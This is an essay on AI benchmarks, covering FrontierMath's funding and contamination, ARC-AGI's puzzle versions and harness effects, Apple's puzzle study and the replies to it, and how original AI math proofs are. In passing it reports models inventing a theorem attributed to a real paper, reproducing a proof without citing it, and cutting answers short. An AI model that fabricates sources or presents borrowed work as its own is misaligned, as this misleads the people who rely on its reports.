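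Another method is to alter a known question so that the memorized answer becomes wrong. If a tester changes a famous problem about 12 coins to one about 13, a model that still gives the old answer is reciting it from memory. Epoch AI ran a test like this by accident. Most problems in its original FrontierMath exam are secret, but a few are public as samples, and one of these contained a mistake in its wording. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, several models had been answering 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the problem as misprinted. They had evidently worked on the problem as written instead of reciting Epoch AI's stored answer. This is good evidence about that one question but little evidence about the others.

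A tester can also hide part of a test item and ask the model to fill it in. A model that has never seen the item may guess the missing part from context, but it should rarely do so across a whole exam. Wohnig and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 supplied 57% of the hidden answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, which they call well above chance. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so we can't tell from this result whether current models have memorized less. Completion tests also miss a model that trained on reworded questions. Wohnig and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's Llama 4 gained from paraphrased test items, which a search for exact matches would not reveal.

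### FrontierMath and its sponsor

FrontierMath seemed to avoid most of these weaknesses. Epoch AI launched it in November 2024 with unpublished questions that mathematicians had written for it. A typical problem would take a specialist several hours, and the hardest would take days. The answer is usually a number or a formula, so a program can mark it. Epoch AI reported that existing models solved less than 2% of the problems, and presented this as evidence of a large gap between AI and the mathematical community.

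On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. By then Epoch AI had disclosed OpenAI's support, but few people knew what OpenAI had received in return. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. Epoch AI then published *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems for which it would get only the questions.

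The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before naming OpenAI in public. Epoch AI asked before the launch in November and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract didn't stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, and many of them didn't know. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, who said it should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, especially with the mathematicians.

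Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems. The agreement was verbal, and outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it. He wrote on LessWrong that the held-out set "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", but Epoch AI said in a fuller statement that it was still finalizing the set. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer wrote of the "collapse" of the benchmark and objected that OpenAI had secretly paid for it and got privileged access. Romer was right about the conflict of interest, but what happened to the o3 score has a more ordinary explanation.

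### Two scores for o3

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's. The higher December score came from a version of o3 that used more computing power than the one customers received. OpenAI may also have used a better harness, and it tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

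Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had noticed the same pattern in the announcement of the smaller o3-mini, which had one score of 10% or less and another of at least 25%. Epoch AI's own test of o3-mini gave 11%. Glazer was "pretty sure" that the public could not get the higher performance from the model. He had also read the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run. It was extremely long, and the model caught many of its own errors.

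This makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation for the gap, because a model that has memorized an answer needs little computing to recall it. The 25.2% result was probably real, but the headline misled customers about what they would be able to use.

### From 2% to 94%

The scores then rose quickly, though the exam also changed along the way.

| Date | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best model at launch | Under 2% |
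| December 2024 | o3, tested by OpenAI | 25.2% |
| April 2025 | Released o3, tested by Epoch AI | About 10% |
| October 2025 | Best single run | 29% |
| End of 2025 | Best model | 40.7% |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% |
| September 2026 | Best model | 94% |

Forecasters predicted the first part of this rise well but did worse on the rest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025, almost exactly the actual figure. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts he had published in March 2025, including one of 32% for the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September. Even the makers of the exam were too cautious. When the record was 50%, Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that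 they expected saturation within a year or two, but it took a few months.

Two changes to the exam helped. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per problem, because they were increasingly running out. The second change, correcting faulty problems, was much more important. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. On June 12 it released a new version, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%.

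If a third of the questions or stored answers were wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored only about 67% on the old version. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would then equal roughly 75% on a corrected exam, and more than half of the jump from 50% to 94% would have come from fixing the questions. This is a rough estimate, since some errors may not have changed the answer. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and estimated that even many repeated runs would leave more than 30% unsolved. Many of those problems may have seemed out of reach only because the questions or stored answers were wrong.

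The errors also work as a crude test for leaks. A model that had memorized the answer key would have reproduced its mistakes and scored well above 67% on the old version. No model, including OpenAI's, scored close to that.

### What OpenAI's access can explain

FrontierMath's hardest part, Tier 4, gives better evidence about the later scores. It originally had 50 research-level problems, two of them public. OpenAI had access to 28 of the other 48, and Epoch AI withheld the remaining 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% in 2025. Across its runs, the model solved eight problems, five of which OpenAI couldn't see. If access had helped, one would expect the model to do better on the problems OpenAI could see, although a split like this could easily happen by chance.

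By September 2026 Tier 4 had 41 non-public problems left, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, missing one. Even if all seven problems Epoch AI had removed came from the held-out group, 13 held-out problems remained, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of them. This assumes that OpenAI had not received them in the meantime. Anthropic had no comparable access, because Epoch AI may not share the problems without OpenAI's permission. Claude Fable 5.1 still scored 87.8% in OpenAI's own table, so a high score was possible without that access.

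The two models' scores differ by four problems. OpenAI's access might account for some of that difference, even if the company never trained on FrontierMath questions. Developers try many training methods and keep the ones that work. A company with hundreds of FrontierMath problems and their solutions, ranging from undergraduate to research level, can measure which methods help on this kind of problem. Its competitors have to write their own problems or wait for Epoch AI to test a finished model. The held-out problems don't remove this advantage, because they are similar to those OpenAI can see.

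A held-out set also can't stay perfectly secret. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, Epoch AI has to send the questions to those computers. Epoch was able to test DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company's servers "for data security" because anyone can download that model, but it can't do the same with GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

### When 60 benchmarks stopped separating models

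Akhtar and colleagues also examined which kinds of benchmark wear out sooner. Their saturation index rises as the top scores become too close to tell apart. They started with 190 benchmarks from 61 documents by major developers, added widely cited ones, and selected 60 that used only text and had current scores. Twenty-nine of the 60 scored at least 0.7 on the index, which they class as high, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or above.

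Akhtar and colleagues found that older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. The share was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant when they considered age alone. When they combined all the factors in one model, age still had one of the most consistent effects. After accounting for age, they found no clear effect from how often companies reported a benchmark.

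Larger tests took longer to saturate, but this is partly due to how the index is calculated. Its estimate of random error shrinks as the number of questions grows, so a larger test counts as less saturated than a smaller one with the same gap between top scores. The advice to use larger tests still holds, since they can detect smaller differences between models.

Tests curated by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of a similar age. Multiple-choice tests wore out no faster than those with open-ended answers. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. FrontierMath's results do suggest that secrecy isn't enough. Most of its problems were kept secret from the public, and models still reached 94% in less than two years.

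Akhtar and colleagues also named ARC-AGI, a set of colored-grid puzzles, as a test that had stayed unsaturated for years. In OpenAI's September 2026 table, five models scored between 97.5% and 98.5% on the original version.

People also use the word "saturated" in different ways. On September 12 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) ("The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!") that Astra had solved the one Tier 4 problem no other model had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Yet the five best scores in OpenAI's table ranged from 73.2% to 97.6%, for an index of about 0.18, which is "low" on Akhtar and colleagues' scale. Tier 4 could no longer measure improvements in the best model, but it could still distinguish that model from some of its rivals. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions,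 could do neither. The five best models scored between 93.7% and 96.0%, for an index of about 0.93.

Harder exams of the same kind are becoming impractical to write. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham argues that test-makers can no longer rely on plain-text questions that experts can answer within hours, models cannot answer, and a program can easily mark. He thinks they now have to give up at least one of these features. Benchmarks of open problems, such as FrontierMath Erdős, use questions that no expert yet knows how to answer.

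### Better mathematicians or better exam-takers?

A score of 94% can mean that models became much better at mathematics, or that they became better at this exam. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news if the test was valid, because it shows that models have mastered the task. Testing models on new problems in the same field can help separate the two explanations, because general skill should carry over and exam-specific skill mostly should not.

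Much of the skill did carry over to new problems. First Proof's problems had unpublished solutions that no AI company had commissioned, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten in October 2026. The gold-medal olympiad scores of 2025 also came from new problems. The open problems that AI settled in 2026 had no known answers for it to repeat.

The improvement was uneven, though. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Astra scored a record 170 on an index that combines many mathematics benchmarks, compared with 166 overall, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. With tools, Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, although mathematics makes up 41% of that exam. These results are consistent with Astra's developers having put particular effort into mathematics. Such training can produce real mathematical ability without making the model better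 at everything.

FrontierMath's format also doesn't test whether a model can prove its answer. The model submits short code that returns the answer, and it can run programs while it works. It might calculate small cases, find a pattern and submit the right number without being able to prove that the pattern continues. An open conjecture in Lean requires the whole proof. Astra solved 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems but only two of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. Those conjectures are also far harder, and the model had a budget of $300 for each, so the format explains only part of the gap.

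## Puzzles used to show reasoning or its absence

Puzzles require much less knowledge than exams like FrontierMath. People who think AI can reason favor puzzles because a model can't solve an unfamiliar one just by recalling facts. Skeptics favor them too, because if the rules are in the question and a child could follow them, nobody can blame a failure on a lack of knowledge. Testers can also make many puzzles harder one step at a time to find the point at which a model starts to fail.

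### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is a poor measure, since developers can produce it by giving a system enough practice or built-in knowledge. A chess program that has played itself millions of times may beat a person who has played 100 games, but the person learned far more from each game. A fair comparison therefore has to consider what each player knew at the start and how much each had practiced.

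Chollet introduced the colored-grid puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1 alongside this definition. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors, and each puzzle has its own rule. Solvers need only very basic knowledge, such as the idea that objects hold together, and some simple geometry. If people and machines start with about the same relevant knowledge and see the same few examples, the score should reflect how efficiently they learn.

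A made-up puzzle with three rows and three columns shows what this involves. The solver sees three examples:

1. The first grid has a red cell in the top left corner and is otherwise black. In the answer, the whole top row is red.
2. The second grid has a blue cell in the center. In the answer, the whole middle column is blue.
3. The third grid has a red cell at the left end of the middle row and a blue cell at the top of the middle column. In the answer, the middle row is red and the rest of the middle column is blue.

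After the first example, a solver might guess that the top row always turns red, or that any colored cell fills its row. The second example rules out both guesses and suggests that red fills rows while blue fills columns. The third shows that the cell where a red row and a blue column cross is red. The test grid has a red cell in the bottom left corner and a blue one in the top right. The answer is correct only if the whole bottom row is red, the top two cells of the right column are blue, and the other four cells are black.

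### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

People found the first version easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on its private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The winner of a 2020 competition with 913 teams solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Scores rose little as language models grew, until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, made rapid progress in late 2024. By November 2026, ten models in ARC Prize's *Results* were tied at 98.5%.

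ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the first version's grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. People averaged about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) reported in December that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and that a harness built by Poetiq around Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54% at $30, almost 14 times the cost. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%.

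The foundation says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them solved it. The figure therefore measures what a group can solve together, much as pass@k measures the best of several tries by a model. Poetiq's system had already beaten the human average, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

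Specialized systems also improved. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25%, and that three other teams passed 85%. Entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard with an openly available model. Several agents each wrote and tested a program that turned the example inputs into the outputs, and another step checked and revised their answers. Frieder attributes the result to the combination of many such design choices.

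A system can also do fairly well on these puzzles and be useless for anything else. ARC Prize reports that a network with only about 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. The network cannot hold a conversation or prove a theorem. A score of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence without knowing what else the system can do.

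### ARC-AGI-3 and the importance of memory

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to experiment. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The AI's score on each level is the number of actions a typical successful person takes to finish it, divided by the number the AI takes, squared. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An AI that beats the person gets a small bonus. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. A model that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck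 would score only 6.7%.

The best model when ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Its successor Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July GPT-5.6 reached 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled by the low result, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks.

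The official harness was part of the explanation. It passed on only the notes that the model chose to write in its replies, so the model lost the rest of its reasoning after each move. The score tripled when OpenAI kept that reasoning and turned on "compaction", which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI picked that game to illustrate the gain, so it isn't typical, but the tripled score suggests that the official harness had hidden much of the model's ability.

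NVIDIA (2026) went further in August, announcing that its harness had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. That claim is much weaker than it sounds, because the 100% was for the public games, which are easier, while the 30% matches the model's official score on the private ones. The foundation had already shown that a program could get 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves, and had warned against using those games to measure progress.

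ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% on the private games with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which keeps the model's reasoning between moves. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or $342 each. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

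| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness also affects which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra highlighted the higher figure. That figure seems the better measure of whether the model can learn the games, since a person playing them doesn't forget their reasoning after every move. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies' models under identical conditions.

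### What the makers said a high score would show

The foundation had expected its private puzzles and their variety to prevent memorization. By 2026 it believed that leading models had overfitted to both earlier versions, meaning that training had fitted them too closely to this kind of puzzle. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions, millions of times. After that, the private puzzles require little adaptation. By Chollet's definition, a high score after that much practice is less impressive than the same score without it.

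The foundation's evidence for this was suggestive. The puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, and the test prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor which color each number stands for. Yet Gemini 3's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colors for those numbers. The model had clearly seen ARC-AGI material, but the public puzzles are widely available online, so this doesn't show how much of its score came from practice.

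The foundation said in advance that an AI would beat ARC-AGI-3 if it used no more actions than people on private games it had never seen. With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The foundation had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it solved the games, and acknowledged that it had been wrong.

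At launch, it had said that beating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. In September it called Astra's result meaningful progress and repeated that it was not claiming AGI. It did change its reporting rules after Astra. In March it had planned to keep scores from specially built harnesses off the official leaderboard, but it now began to list provider adapter scores alongside the standard ones. This was reasonable, because the adapter uses general features and contains no tricks for these games.

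The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. According to Faisal, the new test will focus on creating new ideas. The foundation designs each version to measure what AI still can't do, so a low score on a new version mainly shows that its designers can still find something AI can't do. They have had to do so more often, as the first version lasted about five years, the second little more than one, and the third about five months.

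Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, question whether such scores are useful at all. They compared models' ARC-AGI scores with a ranking based on which answers people preferred and with several practical tests. Models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not necessarily do better on the other measures. They conclude that testers should measure performance directly across many tasks and stop looking for a single property called intelligence. Their charts cover a limited set of 2025 models, and people's preferences depend on style as well as ability. But the basic advice is sound, since someone who wants a model to summarize documents should test it on that task.

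### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known use of puzzles to question whether AI reasons is *The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. They distrusted the usual mathematics exams, partly because the models may have seen the problems in training. People had scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but the models had scored lower, which could be a sign of this contamination.

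One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time to rebuild the stack on another peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks need seven moves and ten need 1,023.

In the river crossing puzzle, several actors, each with an agent, have to cross in a boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people when there were two or three pairs, and three when there were more pairs.

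Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and wrote less. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, but on larger ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. The reasoning models also began to write less as they approached this point, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them an explicit method for solving the puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills for planning.

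### The replies to Apple

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with Claude Opus, and said the model had done enough of the work to be first author. The reply's most serious objection was that some of the river crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people, so Apple's scoring counted even a correct answer of "impossible" as a failure.

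Lawsen's other main objection was about the length of the answers. The models had to list every move, at roughly ten tokens each. A full list takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, so the test's 64,000-token limit ruled out a full answer at 13 disks or more. But most of the models failed before nine disks, when the list would have taken only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen pointed out that models sometimes stopped early on purpose, writing that they wanted "to avoid making this too long".

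When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the models may have remembered the program, which appears in many programming textbooks. The result still shows that they could produce the method, whereas Apple had tested whether they could follow it through hundreds of moves without a mistake.

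Rare mistakes alone can look like a collapse on longer puzzles. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, it will solve the eight-disk puzzle about 77% of the time, the ten-disk puzzle 36% and the 12-disk puzzle less than 2%. Most people would also slip somewhere in the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks. But rare mistakes don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, and they don't fully excuse the failures, since reliability over many steps matters in real work.

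Later tests supported part of each side's case. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that models could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the testers left out the impossible ones. Those large puzzles are easier than they sound because, if the boat holds four people, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. The models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested the Tower of Hanoi, and none of its models reached their token limits, so those limits were not the main cause of their failures.

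Those retests used models from 2025. Current models usually have a tool for running code, so they can write the textbook program and let the computer list the moves, and the number of disks hardly matters. The rules of ARC-AGI-3's games are not in any textbook, but Astra did something similar there when testers gave it such a tool. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. It also solved nearly all the private games without that tool, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can't plan. Apple's results remain good evidence about the models of early 2025.

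### Trick questions and picked failures

Shorter puzzles spread more easily. In 2024 people shared screenshots of chatbots that found only two r's in "strawberry" or that called 9.11 larger than 9.9. Others simplified the classic riddle about a farmer crossing a river with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage. Asked how a farmer and one goat could cross in a boat with room for both, a model might send the boat back and forth several times, as in the original riddle.

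These questions test different things. Counting letters is harder for models than it looks because they receive text as tokens, which often contain several letters. In software version numbers, 9.11 does come after 9.9. The goat question is more revealing because the model repeats a familiar solution even though the problem has changed. This is a clear case of pattern reuse, but it doesn't show how often the model reuses patterns.

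A screenshot of a chatbot failing an easy question doesn't show how often it fails. If a chatbot answers 99.9% of easy questions correctly and people ask it a million of them, it will still make 1,000 mistakes. Somebody will post the silliest one, while the 999,000 correct answers go mostly unposted. The same selection effect makes a weak system look strong when a company announces only its successes. A famous trick question also quickly becomes useless as a test through contamination, because the question and its answer end up in training data.

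Picking a whole benchmark can have a similar effect. In July 2026 The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* contrasted the model's mathematical successes with its "scandalous" 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The score was accurate, and the contrast was a fair objection to claims that the model could do anything. But the article used the test on which the model did unusually badly; it had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Less than two months later, OpenAI's next model got almost everything right on ARC-AGI-3.

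### What a fairer sample shows

A fair sample of easy puzzles would include puzzles whether or not current models fail them, and would report every result. The ARC-AGI tests meet the second condition better than the first. Their makers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and they revise games that too few people can finish. For ARC-AGI-3, ten people tried each game, and at least two had to complete it. A game that each person had only a 20% chance of finishing would meet that requirement about 62% of the time. The comparison therefore favors people over AI, at least at launch.

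The best models now do very well even on this sample. They score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as the two human testers, and miss only about one in 20 of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A person can still find an easy question that one of these models gets wrong, but that mistake would no longer be good evidence that the model can't solve unfamiliar puzzles.

Cheaper and older models tend to do much worse. Of the 19 models with an ARC-AGI-3 score on the foundation's list from June to November 2026, seven scored above 70%, while ten scored about 10% or less. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scored 2.8%, a month after Astra had nearly completed the test. Someone who sees a small, inexpensive model fail badly at a puzzle may wrongly conclude that the best models would fail too.

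## Whether AI solutions reuse known methods or contain new ideas

A puzzle-maker can invent a rule that no model has seen, whereas a research problem comes with a large published literature. A correct solution may rely on that literature almost entirely or very little. Most solutions fall somewhere between reasoning and copying, although people who argue about them in public usually treat these as the only two possibilities.

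Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques. The table adds adaptation between these two and new methods beyond recombination.

| Step | What the system does | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Finds a solution that someone has already published | Ten Erdős problems, October 2025 |
| Adaptation | Reworks the proof of a closely related result | First Proof's Problem 2 |
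| Recombination | Puts known methods together in a new way | First Proof's Problem 5, the unit distance conjecture |
| New method | Introduces a technique or concept that the literature lacks | Possibly part of the Riemann proof |

A single proof can involve several of these steps. Formal checking doesn't help distinguish them, since Lean checks whether an argument is valid, not whether it is new. *From Solvers to Research* therefore treats originality as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

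### Finding a published solution

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. The website had listed them as open only because Bloom didn't know about those papers. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing.

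Part of the trouble was the word "found", which can mean either locating an existing solution or discovering a new one. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had been clearer a few days earlier, writing that GPT-5 had dealt with problem 339 by realizing that someone had solved it 20 years before. Weil's post said the problems had been unsolved, which made a good literature search sound like a mathematical breakthrough.

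Finding old solutions can still be difficult. A paper may use different terminology or mention the solution only in passing, so a keyword search can easily miss it.

A model can also appear to solve a problem using a known result when it has made that result up. First Proof's second batch, the spring 2026 test with unpublished solutions, included a geometry problem from Larry Guth of MIT. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro easily deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's own papers, but the paper contains no such theorem. The model had invented a theorem that was almost the same as the result it had to prove.

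### Adapting a close relative

Problem 2 in the same test came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University. It concerned Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip a half twist and joining its ends. Schwartz had recently published a proof that a paper strip must be at least √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide to form such a band without passing through itself. The new problem was to find a similar result for bands built from triangles.

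Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting Schwartz's earlier proof to the new setting. Abouzaid and colleagues report that ProofCouncil, the harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, followed parts of Schwartz's paper line by line. It kept his terms, "T-patterns" and "bends", and even his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited him. The UCLA system cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's, an omission one reviewer found "pretty shocking".

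The Princeton system failed because it applied Schwartz's published theorem directly, although the theorem didn't cover bands of this kind. The other three systems did more than copy, since they had to work out how to adapt the old proof. Although this problem is the clearest case of adaptation, ProofCouncil's solution also had a second half, a band built from six triangles, that surprised the reviewers.

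Referees flagged missing or incorrect citations in more than half of the 39 solutions. This makes novelty harder to judge, because readers who don't know the earlier work may mistake a borrowed argument for a new one. On Problem 1, two systems used arguments similar to those in a paper by the logician Dan Turetsky without mentioning it. Because the keywords matched, the referees suspected that the systems had been exposed to the paper, but couldn't be sure.

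Abouzaid and colleagues also found that the systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published results. The solutions often covered routine steps in meticulous detail but the hardest part only briefly, sometimes with no justification beyond "standard arguments". Both findings suggest that the systems relied heavily on adapting known methods, though ten problems are too few to show how much.

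### Recombining known methods

Problem 5 had a more original solution. The problem concerned an equation that roughly describes a string that random impacts keep jostling while another force pulls on it. The task was to prove that the string settles into the same long-run statistical pattern however it starts.

Without the pull, the equation is much simpler and mathematicians already know its long-run pattern. ProofCouncil divided time into short intervals, estimated the effect of the pull in each, and combined the estimates using the stochastic sewing lemma, a published result by Khoa Lê. This showed that the pull is a small disturbance compared with the noise. The equation with the pull can't have two different long-run patterns, because they would have to occupy entirely separate sets of shapes, and a disturbance that small can't separate them.

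All three reviewers rated the proof essentially flawless and considered it novel, although the lemma was already known and the argument followed a classical route after the main estimate. The contributors' own proof used the same lemma, but ProofCouncil used it differently and got a somewhat stronger intermediate result. The other three systems failed, including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model ProofCouncil mainly relies on, which misquoted a theorem at the difficult step. Systems of that time could therefore find the new combination, but not reliably.

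The *unit distance* problem led to a more famous recombination. It asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point far enough from the edge is one unit from four others. If the spacing is one-fifth of a unit, that number rises to 12. Four of the 12 are five spacings away along a row or column. The other eight are three spacings away in one direction and four in the other, which also makes one unit because 3² + 4² = 5².

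For larger grids, Erdős chose distances that could be written as such sums of squares in more ways. The number of partners per point then keeps growing, but extremely slowly. In 1946 he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Specifically, for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs should stay below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

OpenAI's model found arrangements that break this limit. It replaced the numbers behind the square grid with larger number systems from algebraic number theory, in which far more of the differences between points have length one. Specialists already knew these number systems well, along with the link between Erdős's grid and sums of squares. The new idea was that more complicated number systems would give more pairs. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field, and reported that people substantially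 improved on it within weeks. The speed of that improvement suggests that mathematicians had been missing the connection between these number systems and the problem.

OpenAI's October 2026 result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, often called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is probably the best-documented case of AI recombining known methods. Experts had expected to need new concepts, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof introduced none and instead revealed connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who had helped develop some of the techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The result is still very important, because most of the consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker version, according to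 Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, whose techniques the proof also used.

### Counterexamples and where they came from

Some solutions are much harder to classify as reusing known methods or containing new ideas because they consist of a single object. On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said that Claude Fable 5 had discovered it.

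The conjecture, from 1939, concerns rules that turn one point into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such rule replaces (x, y, z) with (x, y + x², z). Subtracting x² from the second coordinate undoes it, and the rule leaves volumes unchanged. The conjecture said that if such a rule changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another rule of the same kind can undo it. A counterexample must have this constant factor and still send two different points to the same place, so that nobody could tell from the result which point it came from.

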